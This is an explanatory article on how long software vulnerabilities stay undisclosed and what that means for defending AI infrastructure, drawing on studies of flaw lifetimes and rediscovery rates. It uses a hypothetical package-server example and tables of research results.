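# Defending AI Infrastructure Against Long-Undisclosed Software Vulnerabilities

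## What an undisclosed vulnerability is, and what AI infrastructure consists of

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software, firmware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Virtually every large program contains some. Developers catch many early, but others stay in widely used code for years before anyone reports them, and for part of that time a few people may know about them and keep them secret. Criminals, militaries and governments can all use such a flaw, because the software's maker cannot fix a mistake it doesn't know about.

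Organisations that train and serve AI models run largely the same servers, operating systems and open-source libraries as everyone else, so they are exposed to the same undisclosed vulnerabilities. They also run a layer of newer, less tested software on top. The files they keep on these machines are unusually valuable. The most valuable are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

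### Flaw, exploit, zero-day, n-day

Suppose an AI laboratory runs a package server, an internal machine where its engineers and training jobs download software libraries. Only a library's maintainers should be able to replace it. Years ago, a developer at the company that makes the server rewrote the permission check and forgot one case, so in some circumstances the server accepts a replacement from anyone on the network. Mistakes of this kind are common.

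*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines vulnerabilities broadly, as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This includes cases that don't involve faulty code, such as a server that ships with a default password.

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, usually a program. Building one is a separate task from finding the flaw, but it need not take long. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 privately held exploits and put the median development time at 22 days.

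They define a zero-day as a vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a fix. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw, which is usually zero. But a flaw the maker knows about and is still repairing also counts, because no fix has been released. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that attackers can still exploit on systems without the fix. For example, if two laboratories run the same package server and only one has updated it, the other remains exposed.

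### The dates in a flaw's life

Six dates matter for the package server. The time to patch is the only interval between consecutive dates that has a settled name; the other names in the table are plain descriptions.

| Date | What happens | Interval since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2017 | Introduced: the faulty check enters the code | – |
| 1 March 2021 | Found privately: an outside group discovers the flaw, builds an exploit and tells nobody | Undiscovered period: 4 years |
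| 1 January 2026 | Reported: a researcher with no link to the group finds the same flaw and tells the maker | Unreported period: 4 years 10 months |
| 1 April 2026 | Fixed: the maker releases a corrected version | Time to patch: 3 months |
| 15 April 2026 | Disclosed: maker and researcher publish an account of the flaw | Disclosure delay: 2 weeks |
| 1 July 2026 | Fix installed: the laboratory updates its server | Exposure after disclosure: 11 weeks |

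The flaw is a zero-day until 1 April. From 15 April it is an n-day on every server without the update. Between those dates it is strictly neither, because a fix exists but nobody has announced what it repairs.

Three longer spans recur in research on the subject. The lifetime in code runs from the change that introduced the flaw to the change that fixed it, here nine years and one month. The private life runs from the first private discovery to public disclosure, a little over five years. The patch gap runs from the release of the fix to its installation on a given system, three months at this laboratory and perhaps a day at another. These spans overlap, so adding them together makes no sense. Better code review shortens the lifetime in code, anyone who finds and reports the flaw ends its private life, and the laboratory's own administrators mostly determine the patch gap.

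None of the three shows how long this laboratory was in danger. If the laboratory first installed the package server on 1 July 2022, the outside group could have used its exploit there for four years, until 1 July 2026.

Press reports often mix these quantities up. Ablon and Bogart's best-known figure is an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, counted from initial discovery. Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years* correctly defines this as the time between first private discovery and public disclosure. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) applies the same number to "undetected" security holes, although someone had detected every vulnerability in the data. For the package server, a reader of the Federal Times article would count from 2017, whereas RAND's method counts from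 2021. A shorter figure, 312 days, is also cited as the duration of zero-day attacks. It comes from a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş and measures how long attacks ran before disclosure, so the count starts even later, at the first attack the researchers could see.

Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, distinguishes accidental flaws from planted ones. With an accidental flaw, the exposure starts only when an attacker has found it and built an exploit. Someone who plants a flaw probably has the exploit ready on the day the code goes in, so there is no undiscovered period and the private life is about as long as the lifetime in code. Lohn's example is two malicious changes to ScreenOS, the operating system of Juniper's firewalls, which Juniper disclosed in 2015. One was a hardcoded password that a casual reader of the code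 could have noticed, and the other was a subtle change to the encryption. Both had been in the product for years.

Lohn lists four ways for the exposure to end: defenders catch an attacker using the flaw, testers find it, developers notice it while revising the code, or a developer rewrites the passage for another reason and unknowingly removes the flaw. In the fourth case, the flaw's lifetime in code is over, but there is no discovery to record or disclose, so people who still run the old version get no warning.

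The public record seldom holds the full sequence of dates for a real flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, searched open databases for the dates of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% and a fix date for 15.7%, but found no dates for when the maker was told. Introduction dates are missing because the records list affected versions without saying when those versions appeared. Only each organisation knows when it installed a fix. Discovery dates existed for 362 vulnerabilities, but nearly all came from the Linux distributor Red Hat and show when Red Hat learned of the flaw. More than half of them fall after public disclosure. Measuring how long a flaw was in the code therefore requires working through the code's history, and measuring how long people knew about it before disclosure depends on the cooperation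 of those who kept it secret.

### Reporting a flaw

Coordinated disclosure is the usual procedure for getting from a private discovery to an installed fix. In CERT/CC's account, it starts when the finder reports the flaw to the maker, or to a neutral coordinator if the maker does not answer or if many makers share the faulty component. The maker checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other reports, and prepares and tests a fix. The finder and the maker then publish, and the people who run the software install the fix. Until publication, the finder and the maker usually keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, which for the package server lasts from 1 January to 15 April.

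An embargo keeps the details from attackers who do not yet have them, but it does not stop the outside group, which has had an exploit since 2021. Neither the researcher nor the maker can know that the group exists. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as the embargo lengthens and more parties join, and that someone else may find the vulnerability at any time. It treats evidence of active exploitation as a strong reason to publish sooner.

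Once a flaw is public, or about to be, it normally receives a CVE identifier, a reference number that everyone can use for it. The MITRE Corporation has maintained the CVE catalogue since 1999 with US government sponsorship, according to NIST, the US standards institute. MITRE and authorised software makers, researchers and response teams around the world assign the numbers. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's copy of the catalogue held 418,263 records in November 2026.

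Two rules limit what an AI laboratory can learn from those records. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), an authority must not assign an identifier to a flaw unless it intends to disclose the flaw or expects it to become public anyway. The outside group's discovery in March 2021 therefore produces no identifier, and a scanner that compares installed software with the catalogue will miss the flaw in any copy of the package server until the disclosure in April 2026, more than five years later. The rules also advise against identifiers for products that were never publicly available, which excludes tools a laboratory has written for its own use. For publicly released AI software, an authority may not decide for or against an identifier based on the type of technology alone.

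### The layers of AI infrastructure

AI infrastructure is the hardware, firmware, software and services that people use to train, store and serve models. Researchers have published flaws at every level.

The lowest layer is the server's firmware, the software stored in its chips, which starts the machine before any operating system loads. Most servers also have a management controller, a small second computer on the main board with its own processor and network connection. Administrators use it to switch the server on or reinstall its software remotely, and it keeps running while the rest of the machine is off. An intruder who controls it may keep access even after all the software above it is reinstalled.

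Accelerators are the chips that do the arithmetic for training and inference. Most are graphics processors (GPUs), and some are custom designs such as Google's TPUs. They have their own firmware, and programs reach them through a driver, part of which usually runs with the operating system's highest privileges.

The operating system is nearly always Linux. Engineers run most programs in containers, each of which bundles a program with the libraries it needs and isolates it from programs in other containers. Containers on one machine normally share the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw can break the isolation between all of them. This is the simplest case of a shared flaw, a vulnerability that defeats several defences because they all rely on the same component.

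A large training run can occupy thousands of servers. The cluster scheduler, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, decides which machines run each job and starts the job on them. This requires authority over every machine in the cluster, so an attacker who controls the scheduler has close to full control of the cluster.

The programs that deal with models directly run above the scheduler. A training framework such as PyTorch or JAX turns a researcher's description of a model into operations on the accelerators, and it depends on many smaller packages that other people maintain. An inference server such as vLLM loads a trained model and answers requests. It processes whatever customers send, so strangers have more contact with it than with any layer below.

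The model store holds the weights, the intermediate copies saved during training, and often the datasets. Package and model registries distribute software libraries, container images and model files. Many laboratories run internal registries that copy from public ones, such as PyPI for Python packages and Hugging Face for models. The AI supply chain consists of these downloads and the datasets, drivers, firmware and hosted services that come from outside the laboratory.

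The faulty package server is one of the registries. The libraries it serves run inside training jobs and inference servers, with whatever access those programs have. An inventory of sensitive machines might well leave the server out because it holds no weights and has no accelerators.

### What an intruder could want

Model weights are the obvious target. They are kept as files in the model store and are also in the memory of every machine that is training or serving the model, so guarding the store alone does not protect them. Once someone has copied the weights, the laboratory cannot take them back. Training data may include personal records, licensed text or customers' conversations, so its theft can also harm people outside the laboratory.

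Credentials, meaning passwords, keys and access tokens, are mainly useful for reaching other systems. A job that starts on one machine often carries a token for the model store, another for the registry and perhaps a third for a cloud provider. The damage from a break-in at a minor server therefore depends largely on which credentials the intruder finds there.

Some intruders would rather change a model than steal it. By altering the training data, the training code or the weights, they could make the model behave differently in situations they choose. Such a change may be hard to notice because nobody can check billions of weights by reading them. Limits on outgoing traffic do little to prevent it, since the intruder only needs to write to a file and doesn't have to move large amounts of data out. Computing time is the most obvious target because accelerators are expensive. An intruder can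 run their own jobs on them, although the extra load tends to show up on somebody's bill.

### Why patching is not enough

If the laboratory had installed every update within an hour of its release, it would have avoided the package server's three months of exposure between 1 April and 1 July 2026. The server would still have been exposed for the 45 months before that, because there was no fix to install. These durations come from an invented case, but every flaw that someone finds and keeps secret has an initial period when patching cannot help.

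Ablon and Bogart observe that attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep their systems up to date, while known flaws are enough against the others. Patching quickly is therefore worthwhile, because it shuts out attackers who have no zero-days. But the better a laboratory patches, the larger the share of its remaining risk that comes from flaws nobody has reported.

Lohn writes that little can be done defensively against a flaw known only to the attacker. This is roughly true of the flaw itself, because the laboratory cannot repair the permission check or search its logs for an attack that nobody has described. But years before anyone reports the flaw, the laboratory can still decide which machines the package server may connect to, which credentials it stores, and whether a training job will run a library that has changed since someone last checked it.

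## How long flaws stay in code before anyone reports them

The faulty check in the package server stayed in the code for nine years and one month. Published averages for real flaws range from about two years to more than eight, partly because flaws last longer in some software and partly because researchers count different things.

Nearly all of these figures describe open-source software, because outsiders can't trace a flaw through a code history that a company keeps private. They therefore exclude much of the firmware and some of the drivers in an AI cluster. The figures also include the time to patch, but for the package server that was only three months of the nine years.

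### Tracing a flaw to its origin

Developers keep source code in a version control system, usually git, which stores every change, called a commit, with its date and author. The command git blame shows which commit last changed each line of a file. To find out when a flaw was introduced, researchers take the commit that fixed it and run git blame on the affected lines as they stood before the fix.

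The last person to change a line often had nothing to do with the mistake. Suppose the fix of 1 April 2026 replaces four lines of the permission check. Two date from the March 2017 rewrite that introduced the flaw. Another developer renamed a variable in the other two in March 2023, so git blame attributes those lines to the renaming.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) estimates when a flaw was introduced by taking the most recent date among the lines that its fix deleted or modified. For the package server, this gives March 2023 and a lifetime of three years and one month, which is six years too short. Li and Paxson chose this rule to get a lower bound. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) tested the rule on 1,171 flaws whose origins maintainers and researchers had already traced, and found that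 it underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average.

Identifying the exact commit that introduced a flaw works less well than advocates of the approach hoped. An earlier tool, VCCFinder, selects the commit that git blame returns most often. Its developers checked 96 of its results by hand and put its accuracy at 96%. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 40% on the flaws with known origins. They suspect that the manual check overstated the accuracy, because even people find it hard to recognise these commits.

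### Estimating a date instead of a commit

Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore estimated only when each flaw entered the code, not which commit introduced it. They chose 11 large projects written mainly in C or C++, each with at least 100 CVE identifiers. They linked 5,914 of 11,959 identifiers to fixing commits, using commit messages, bug-tracker numbers, references in the US National Vulnerability Database and lists that others had compiled.

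For each fix, the researchers ignore changes to tests, comments and blank lines, and run git blame on every line the fix removed. Fixing a forgotten check often only adds code, so they also run it on the lines just before and after each added block, unless the block is a whole new function, which a developer could have put anywhere. They treat a single added line the same way if it contains a function call or a keyword such as "if" or "return".

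The result is a list of suspect commits. The estimated date of introduction is their average, weighted by how often git blame named each one:

estimated date = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here d is the date of a commit and b is the number of times git blame pointed to it. In the package server, git blame traces two lines to March 2017 and two to March 2023, so the estimated date is March 2020 and the estimated lifetime is six years and one month. That is three years too short, half the error of the lower-bound rule. For other flaws, the neighbouring lines may be older than the mistake, which makes the estimated lifetime too long.

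Some flaws have no single starting date. One CVE identifier for the Linux kernel's Bluetooth drivers covers the same omission in five commits over eight years. Under the definition, such a flaw's lifetime runs from the earliest commit that contributed to it to the last commit that fixed it. If a developer accidentally removes a flaw and someone later puts it back, the lifetime includes the time it was absent.

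The method is close to useless for a single flaw, because its errors have a standard deviation of 933 days, more than two and a half years. But overestimates and underestimates are about equally common, so they largely cancel in an average. Alexopoulos and colleagues calculate a 95% margin of error of 395 days for an average over 20 flaws, 250 days for 50 flaws and 176 days for 100. They report no average based on fewer than 20 flaws.

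These margins assume that the errors average zero, but for flaws with known origins the estimates were on average 117 days too long, against a true mean of 1,248 days. A larger sample would not correct this bias. The known origins also come from only three projects (Linux, the Chromium browser and the Apache web server), so the method's accuracy for the other eight is extrapolated. An error of roughly 10% would still be small compared with the differences between projects.

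### Two years in Chromium, nearly nine in tcpdump

The table gives the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, converted from days to years.

| Project | What it is | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | Network traffic recorder | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PHP | Programming language for websites | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PostgreSQL | Database | 6.4 | 5.9 |
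| Apache httpd | Web server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark | Network traffic analyser | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| QEMU | Virtual machine software | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Firefox | Browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| FFmpeg | Audio and video library | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Chromium | Browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Across all flaws, the mean time in the code before a report is 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and the median is just under three years. Linux and the two browsers account for about three quarters of the flaws, so these figures mostly reflect those three projects. Weighting every project equally raises the mean to 5.3 years. For an AI laboratory, the rows for Linux, OpenSSL and QEMU are more useful than either mean, because its servers are more likely to run those than a browser.

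The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, with a share of about e^(−t/1501) of the flaws still unfixed after t days. On this curve, developers fix half of the flaws within 1,041 days and 63% within the mean of 1,501 days. In the actual data, the slowest tenth took more than 3,520 days, or 9.6 years. Taken literally, the exponential curve implies that a flaw that has escaped notice for eight years is no closer to discovery than one introduced yesterday. The curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, and it describes only flaws that somebody eventually found.

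### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

Alexopoulos and colleagues grouped flaws by the year they were fixed and found that the mean lifetime rose by about 43 days per year in data up to 2020. Linux, Chromium and Apache httpd show clear increases. Four other projects also show increases, but from less data, and the remaining four, including Firefox, show no particular trend. The estimation method doesn't seem to have caused the rise. For Linux flaws with known origins, the true lifetimes rose by 155 days per year between 2011 and 2020, and their estimated lifetimes rose by 163.

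The rising average age of reported flaws may be a good sign. In 2010 the Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet quoted a prominent kernel developer who said that most of the security holes then being reported were very old and had been found with new analysis tools. If so, developers were removing flaws faster than they added them, and the average age rose because few young flaws were left to find. A more pessimistic explanation is that developers keep adding flaws at least as fast as they remove them, and flaws get older because the code does.

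Alexopoulos and colleagues favour the more pessimistic explanation. They argue that if young flaws were becoming scarce, the distribution of lifetimes should gradually change shape, but it stayed exponential while its mean increased. The average age of all lines of code rose along with the age of the flaws. More encouragingly, they report that flawed code is younger on average than code in general and that the gap has widened in Chromium, which may mean that the oldest parts have few flaws left.

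The study also tested for an effect of fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Open-source projects widely adopted modern fuzzing tools around 2016. Memory errors are the natural target of fuzzing, but in Linux their mean age when fixed showed neither of the changes one would expect: a jump as the tools cleared out old mistakes, then a drop to well below the earlier level.

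One likely reason is that nobody ever finishes fuzzing a large program. Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017, then resumed the work and reported more in 2019. Two of the five longest-lived flaws with known origins were in USB drivers, and each had lasted about 5,000 days. Some of the benefit of fuzzing may also be missing from the data, because developers often fix the flaws a fuzzer finds before the next release, and those flaws usually get no CVE identifier.

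### How unfound flaws distort the average

Studies of this kind cannot include flaws that nobody has found yet, so the average age of found flaws can rise while the software gets safer.

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that have been in the code for ten years. In year 1, the developers also find all 40 new flaws, each a year old. From year 2, they write safer code with only 20 new flaws per year, and they have a much better tool for searching the old code.

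| Year | New flaws found, aged 1 | Old flaws found | Mean age of flaws found | Old flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5, aged 10 | 2.0 years | 95 |
| 2 | 20 | 60, aged 11 | 8.5 years | 35 |
| 3 | 20 | 25, aged 12 | 7.1 years | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10, aged 13 | 5.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | none | 1.0 year | 0 |

Between years 1 and 2 the mean age more than quadruples, although developers have halved the number of new flaws and removed most of the old ones. The year 1 mean was misleadingly low because it left out 95 old flaws. A reader who sees only the yearly means can't tell this program from one whose developers have become slower at finding mistakes. The shape of the distribution helps, which gives the argument of Alexopoulos and colleagues some force. A sudden clear-out like the one in year 2 would show up as a second hump, but a slow improvement in search tools, spread over a decade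 and 11 projects, would be much harder to see.

Real data from Linux show the effect. Kernel developers conventionally add a "Fixes:" tag to a repair to identify the commit that introduced the bug, so researchers can calculate the bug's lifetime without git blame. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, first collected the tagged fixes from 2025 alone and found a mean lifetime of 2.8 years and a median of 1.0. With all 125,183 tagged bugs since 2005, the mean fell to 2.1 years and the median to 0.7. Qu attributes the difference to a backlog, since the 2025 fixes included many old bugs. Using the full dataset also lowered the mean for networking code from 5.2 years to 2.9, but the mean for graphics drivers stayed at 1.4.

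Sorting bugs by the year they entered the code creates the opposite illusion. In Qu's data, bugs from 2014 lasted 3.9 years on average and bugs from 2022 only 0.8 years. But by January 2026, bugs from 2022 could be at most about four years old, so their average leaves out any that will take longer to find. Qu notes this and considers the share of bugs found within a year a fairer measure. That share rose from 31% for bugs from 2014 to 69% for bugs from 2022.

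That share has much the same problem, because it counts only the bugs found so far. If developers have found only half of the bugs from 2022, the true figure is about 35%. Qu's series starts at an even less reliable figure, 0% for bugs introduced in 2010. Developers surely fixed some of those bugs within a year, but few developers probably used the tag at the time, so the data miss their quick fixes. Kernel developers may well have become faster, but these numbers can't show by how much.

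### Why published figures disagree

Alexopoulos and colleagues estimate that Linux flaws last 4.7 years on average, more than twice Qu's figure of 2.1. The estimates probably differ mainly because Qu counted ordinary bugs along with security flaws, while Alexopoulos and colleagues counted only flaws with a CVE identifier. Only 158 of Qu's records have one. Requiring an identifier excludes many short-lived flaws that developers caught before release, which raises the average. Qu's sample is also incomplete, since only about 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix have a proper tag. Qu published the analysis as a blog post that no journal has reviewed, though the method is simple enough for others to repeat.

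The two studies also seem to conflict on whether some kinds of flaw last longer than others. In Qu's data, race conditions, which are errors that appear only when two operations overlap in time, lasted 5.1 years on average, while flaws that cause crashes through empty memory references lasted 2.2 years. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between types within Linux, Chromium or Firefox, and concluded that all types are about equally hard to find. Yet race conditions also had the highest mean of any type in their Linux data, at 5.2 years. They had far fewer flaws to compare than Qu did, so they may have missed a real difference. But Qu assigned the types by searching for keywords in commit messages, which is a crude method.

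One of Qu's cases suggests that some bugs last so long because their effects are slow to appear. In August 2006 a developer repaired a deadlock in the part of the kernel that tracks network connections. The repair introduced a small accounting error that slowly leaked memory and could eventually prevent the system from shutting down a container properly. The developer who fixed the error in August 2025 had to run one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to make it appear.

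Li and Paxson found that a third of security flaws had entered the code more than three years before the fix, while Alexopoulos and colleagues found that nearly half had. Part of the gap comes from the lower-bound rule, which shortens Li and Paxson's lifetime estimates. The samples also differ. Li and Paxson studied 3,094 flaws in 682 projects, many of which were presumably small or young, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues selected big, established programs by requiring a long record of CVE identifiers.

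Iannone and colleagues (2023) studied 3,663 flaws and found that half of them stayed unfixed for more than a year. Because this describes the median, it is best compared with the median of just under three years from Alexopoulos and colleagues, not their mean of four years. GitHub reported 218 weeks, or 4.2 years, in 2020. This matches the pooled mean of Alexopoulos and colleagues almost exactly, but GitHub warns that its figure skews long, so the agreement may be a coincidence. RAND's figure of 6.9 years isn't comparable because it measures how long a flaw stays undisclosed after someone privately discovers it.

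### What AI-assisted searches found in 2026

Searching for flaws increased abruptly in 2026. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman shared a graph of the steep rise in the number of Linux CVE identifiers before a conference in Paris that September. This resembles year 2 of the example, so the average age of newly fixed flaws should jump.

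The 59 bugs that a Microsoft project reported in part of the Linux kernel had a mean age of over eight years, and three were over 20 years old, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*. One researcher and one intern did the work in three months with MDASH, a system that coordinates more than 100 specialised AI agents to find suspected flaws, debate them and prove that they are real. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 59 reports to the kernel's developers, 33 CVE identifiers and 38 merged fixes.

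A search of the code at one moment mostly turns up long-lived flaws, because the short-lived ones are usually gone, so an average of eight years doesn't mean that a typical Linux flaw lasts that long. If developers introduced ten flaws every year, nine lasting one year and one lasting 20, the mean lifetime would be 2.9 years. But after 20 years, the code would contain nine short-lived flaws and 20 long-lived ones at any given time, with a mean age of about seven years. Qu's average of two years and Microsoft's average of eight could therefore both be right.

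For someone protecting a cluster, the age of the flaws in the code today is arguably the more useful number, but Microsoft's sample is at best a rough guide to it. The sample covers only the parts of the kernel that the researchers chose and only flaws that MDASH can find, and only 33 of the 59 bugs had received CVE identifiers. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that, in an earlier test, MDASH found 96% of the confirmed flaws from the previous five years in one Windows component. But people had already found all of those flaws, and nobody can calculate the same percentage for flaws that are still unknown.

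News reports are an even poorer guide to how long flaws usually go unreported, because old flaws make the news partly because of their age. An ITPro article describes a flaw in the web server NGINX dating from 2015 and one in PHP that had lasted almost 15 years. It also mentions a serious Java flaw that dates only from January 2023. The reports do show that old, widely used programs can still contain flaws.

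The oldest flaws are also hard to date with this method, because the main Linux history in git begins in April 2005. The longest-lived bug in Qu's data lasted 20.7 years, almost exactly the length of that history, so it may well be older. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded flaws that trace back to the first git commit from their set of known origins, because the measured lifetimes would be too short. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a flaw that Anthropic's AI programming tool found in the kernel's network file system. The article quotes the developer's original description of the change that introduced the flaw, but its author could not link to the commit because it is older than git.

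## How likely it is that someone else finds a secret flaw

In the package server example, an outside group knew about the faulty check for almost five years before a researcher also found it. How much the group's silence harmed the server's other users depends on who else might have found the flaw in that time. If nobody else would have, a report in 2021 would have protected those users only from that group. If criminals were likely to find it within months, every user was exposed to them for years, because the only company that could fix the server didn't know about the flaw.

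The rediscovery rate is the share of privately known flaws that someone else finds independently in a given period. Ablon and Bogart describe two extremes for a government that holds a stock of such flaws. If its adversaries hold mostly the same flaws, the government loses little by reporting them and protects its citizens. If the two stocks hardly overlap, reporting gives up useful tools and leaves the adversaries' stock intact.

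A second finder can do damage by exploiting the flaw, but can also help by reporting it so that it gets fixed. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) applies the same reasoning to bug bounties, the payments companies offer outsiders for reporting flaws. The value of a report depends partly on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw before the company's own experts did.

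### A private group's 207 exploits

Ablon and Bogart got their data from one group that finds flaws and builds exploits. They call it BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection is a rough stand-in for a capable state's stockpile. The records run from 2002 to 2016 and cover 207 exploits, not counting 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. Microsoft products account for 55 of them and Linux for 39.

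To find out which flaws had become public, three analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web for function names and other identifying details, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw. Trying the exploit on the latest version of the product would have been a more direct test, but in most cases they didn't have permission. They sorted the exploits into seven groups.

| Status | Meaning | Exploits |
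|---|---|---|
| Living | Not public, in a product that the maker still maintains | 66 |
| Immortal | Not public, in a product that no longer gets fixes | 13 |
| Security patch | Someone else found the flaw, and an advisory or fix followed | 69 |
| Publicly shared | Someone else described it in public, but not as a security flaw | 6 |
| Killed by BUSBY | The group published the flaw itself | 8 |
| Code refactor | Developers removed it while revising the code, apparently without noticing it | 21 |
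| Uncertain | The searches did not settle the matter | 24 |

Living and immortal flaws count as "alive". Flaws that BUSBY or anyone else made public count as "dead". The last two groups are neither, since a flaw that disappeared in a code revision still works against older versions. A flaw can also have two statuses at once. For example, developers had copied code containing a flaw from a Microsoft product into another company's product. The flaw became public and was fixed in the Microsoft product but stayed secret in the other.

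Researchers at several exploit-building firms told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because developers change the code, rather than because someone else finds the flaw. In BUSBY's records, however, other people had made 75 of its flaws public, while code revisions had removed 21. Disclosure would still be more common even if every uncertain case were a code revision.

"Alive" only means that the flaw isn't public. If a second secretive group had found one of BUSBY's flaws and also kept quiet, the flaw would still count as alive. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare two private collections but could obtain only one, so they used public disclosures in place of the second. The overlap between two secretive groups could be larger than their figures, because such groups use similar methods, or smaller, because neither group needs more than a few flaws in any one program.

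### How long the flaws stayed secret

Some flaws were still secret when Ablon and Bogart's data ended in March 2016. Leaving these out and averaging only how long the public flaws had stayed secret would give too short a figure. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive. This method includes each flaw for as long as the data cover it, without treating it as public after that.

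The data include usable dates for 127 flaws that were either still secret or made public by others. In the first year after BUSBY found them, 26 became public, so about 79% stayed secret. Of the 96 flaws tracked into a second year, 10 became public, which lowers the share still secret to 71%. Repeating this calculation for later years gives a curve on which a quarter of the flaws are public after 1.51 years, half after 5.07 and three quarters after 9.53.

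The figure of 9.53 years is much less reliable than the other two. Only three flaws were still under observation at the start of the tenth year, and one of them became public during it. That single case lowered the curve from 33% to 20%, with a 95% margin of error from 4% to 44%.

The curve stops before it reaches zero, so the mean private life cannot be calculated from it directly. Ablon and Bogart extended it with an exponential curve, which assumes a constant rate of disclosure. The best fit has a rate of 0.145 per year, which gives a mean of 6.9 years (1 divided by the rate). About 1.6 of those years come from the part of the curve beyond year ten, where there are almost no data.

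The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 5.4 to 8.8 years. Ablon and Bogart's summary mistakenly describes this as the likely life of any given exploit. On their own fitted curve, fewer than one flaw in five has a life within that range. None of the features they tested was a statistically significant predictor of a long or short private life. Linux flaws had a mean of 8.6 years and Windows flaws 6.4, but the Linux figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5.3 to 14.1. The results for open and closed source code were almost the same.

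### Where 5.7% comes from

The other widely quoted result is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. Ablon and Bogart divided the records into 365-day periods. At the end of each period, they counted the flaws that others had made public, removed them from the stock and added any new finds. The 5.7% is the median of these yearly shares. The median falls to 0.87% with 90-day periods, and treating all 14 years as one period gives 40%, so a rediscovery rate can't be interpreted without its time window.

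The 5.7% figure doesn't fit the mean of 6.9 years. If 5.7% of secret flaws became public each year, they would stay secret for an average of 17 years. The fitted curve implies that 13.5% become public each year, more than twice as many.

Much of the gap probably arises because the 5.7% is a share of everything BUSBY had kept, including immortal flaws, flaws that developers had unknowingly removed, and uncertain cases. In the median year, living flaws made up 48% of the total. Leaving out the other categories would raise the rate to roughly 11%. The rate also varied so much from year to year that its standard deviation, 6.8 percentage points, is larger than its median.

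The 5.7% figure is appropriate for a stockpile manager who wants to know how much of the stockpile will be public next year, and 13.5% is appropriate for someone who runs maintained software and wants to know how long a secret flaw in it will stay secret.

### Higher rates in bug reports

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws already reported to the makers of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were each reported by at least two different parties. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

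These figures are corrected. The original abstract, which Schneier (2017) posted in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave a rate of 15% to 20% a year. For Chrome, the first version counted any record marked as duplicate or merged in Google's bug tracker as a rediscovery, which came to 468 of 3,397, or 13.8%. CyberSecPolitics' *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017) objected that a merged record doesn't show that two people found the flaw. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting twice.

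Slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues reported 108 duplicates among 1,739 Chrome flaws (6.2%) after a first manual check. The final version, which drew on newly accessible records, reported 10.8%. The Chrome estimate thus fell by half and then rose by three quarters within a few months, mostly because of decisions about which records to count.

Even the corrected rates are well above 5.7%, and the real difference is larger than it looks because the figures cover different lengths of time. The 12.7% is the share of flaws with a second finder at any point, not an annual rate. People have little reason to report a flaw after the maker has fixed it, so the window for most flaws was probably short. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. For Chrome, this means about 6.5% of all flaws had a second finder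 within a month, a larger share than BUSBY lost in a median year. When Ablon and Bogart divided their data into 30-day periods, the median share lost was zero.

The two studies cover very different flaws. A flaw that is easy to find is more likely to be reported to a bug tracker, and more likely to be reported twice. A skilled private team had found BUSBY's flaws, which public searchers had missed, at least at first. Some researchers believe that the two groups look for different things, with private teams relying more on reading code by hand and public ones more on fuzzing.

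Chrome, Firefox and Android also attract many bounty hunters. For OpenSSL, the interim slides show only two duplicates among 85 flaws, or 2.4%. Earlier estimates also vary with the software. A 2015 model by Moussouris and Siegel, which Ablon and Bogart cite, put the overlap at 9% for software without security testing and 0.08% for more secure software.

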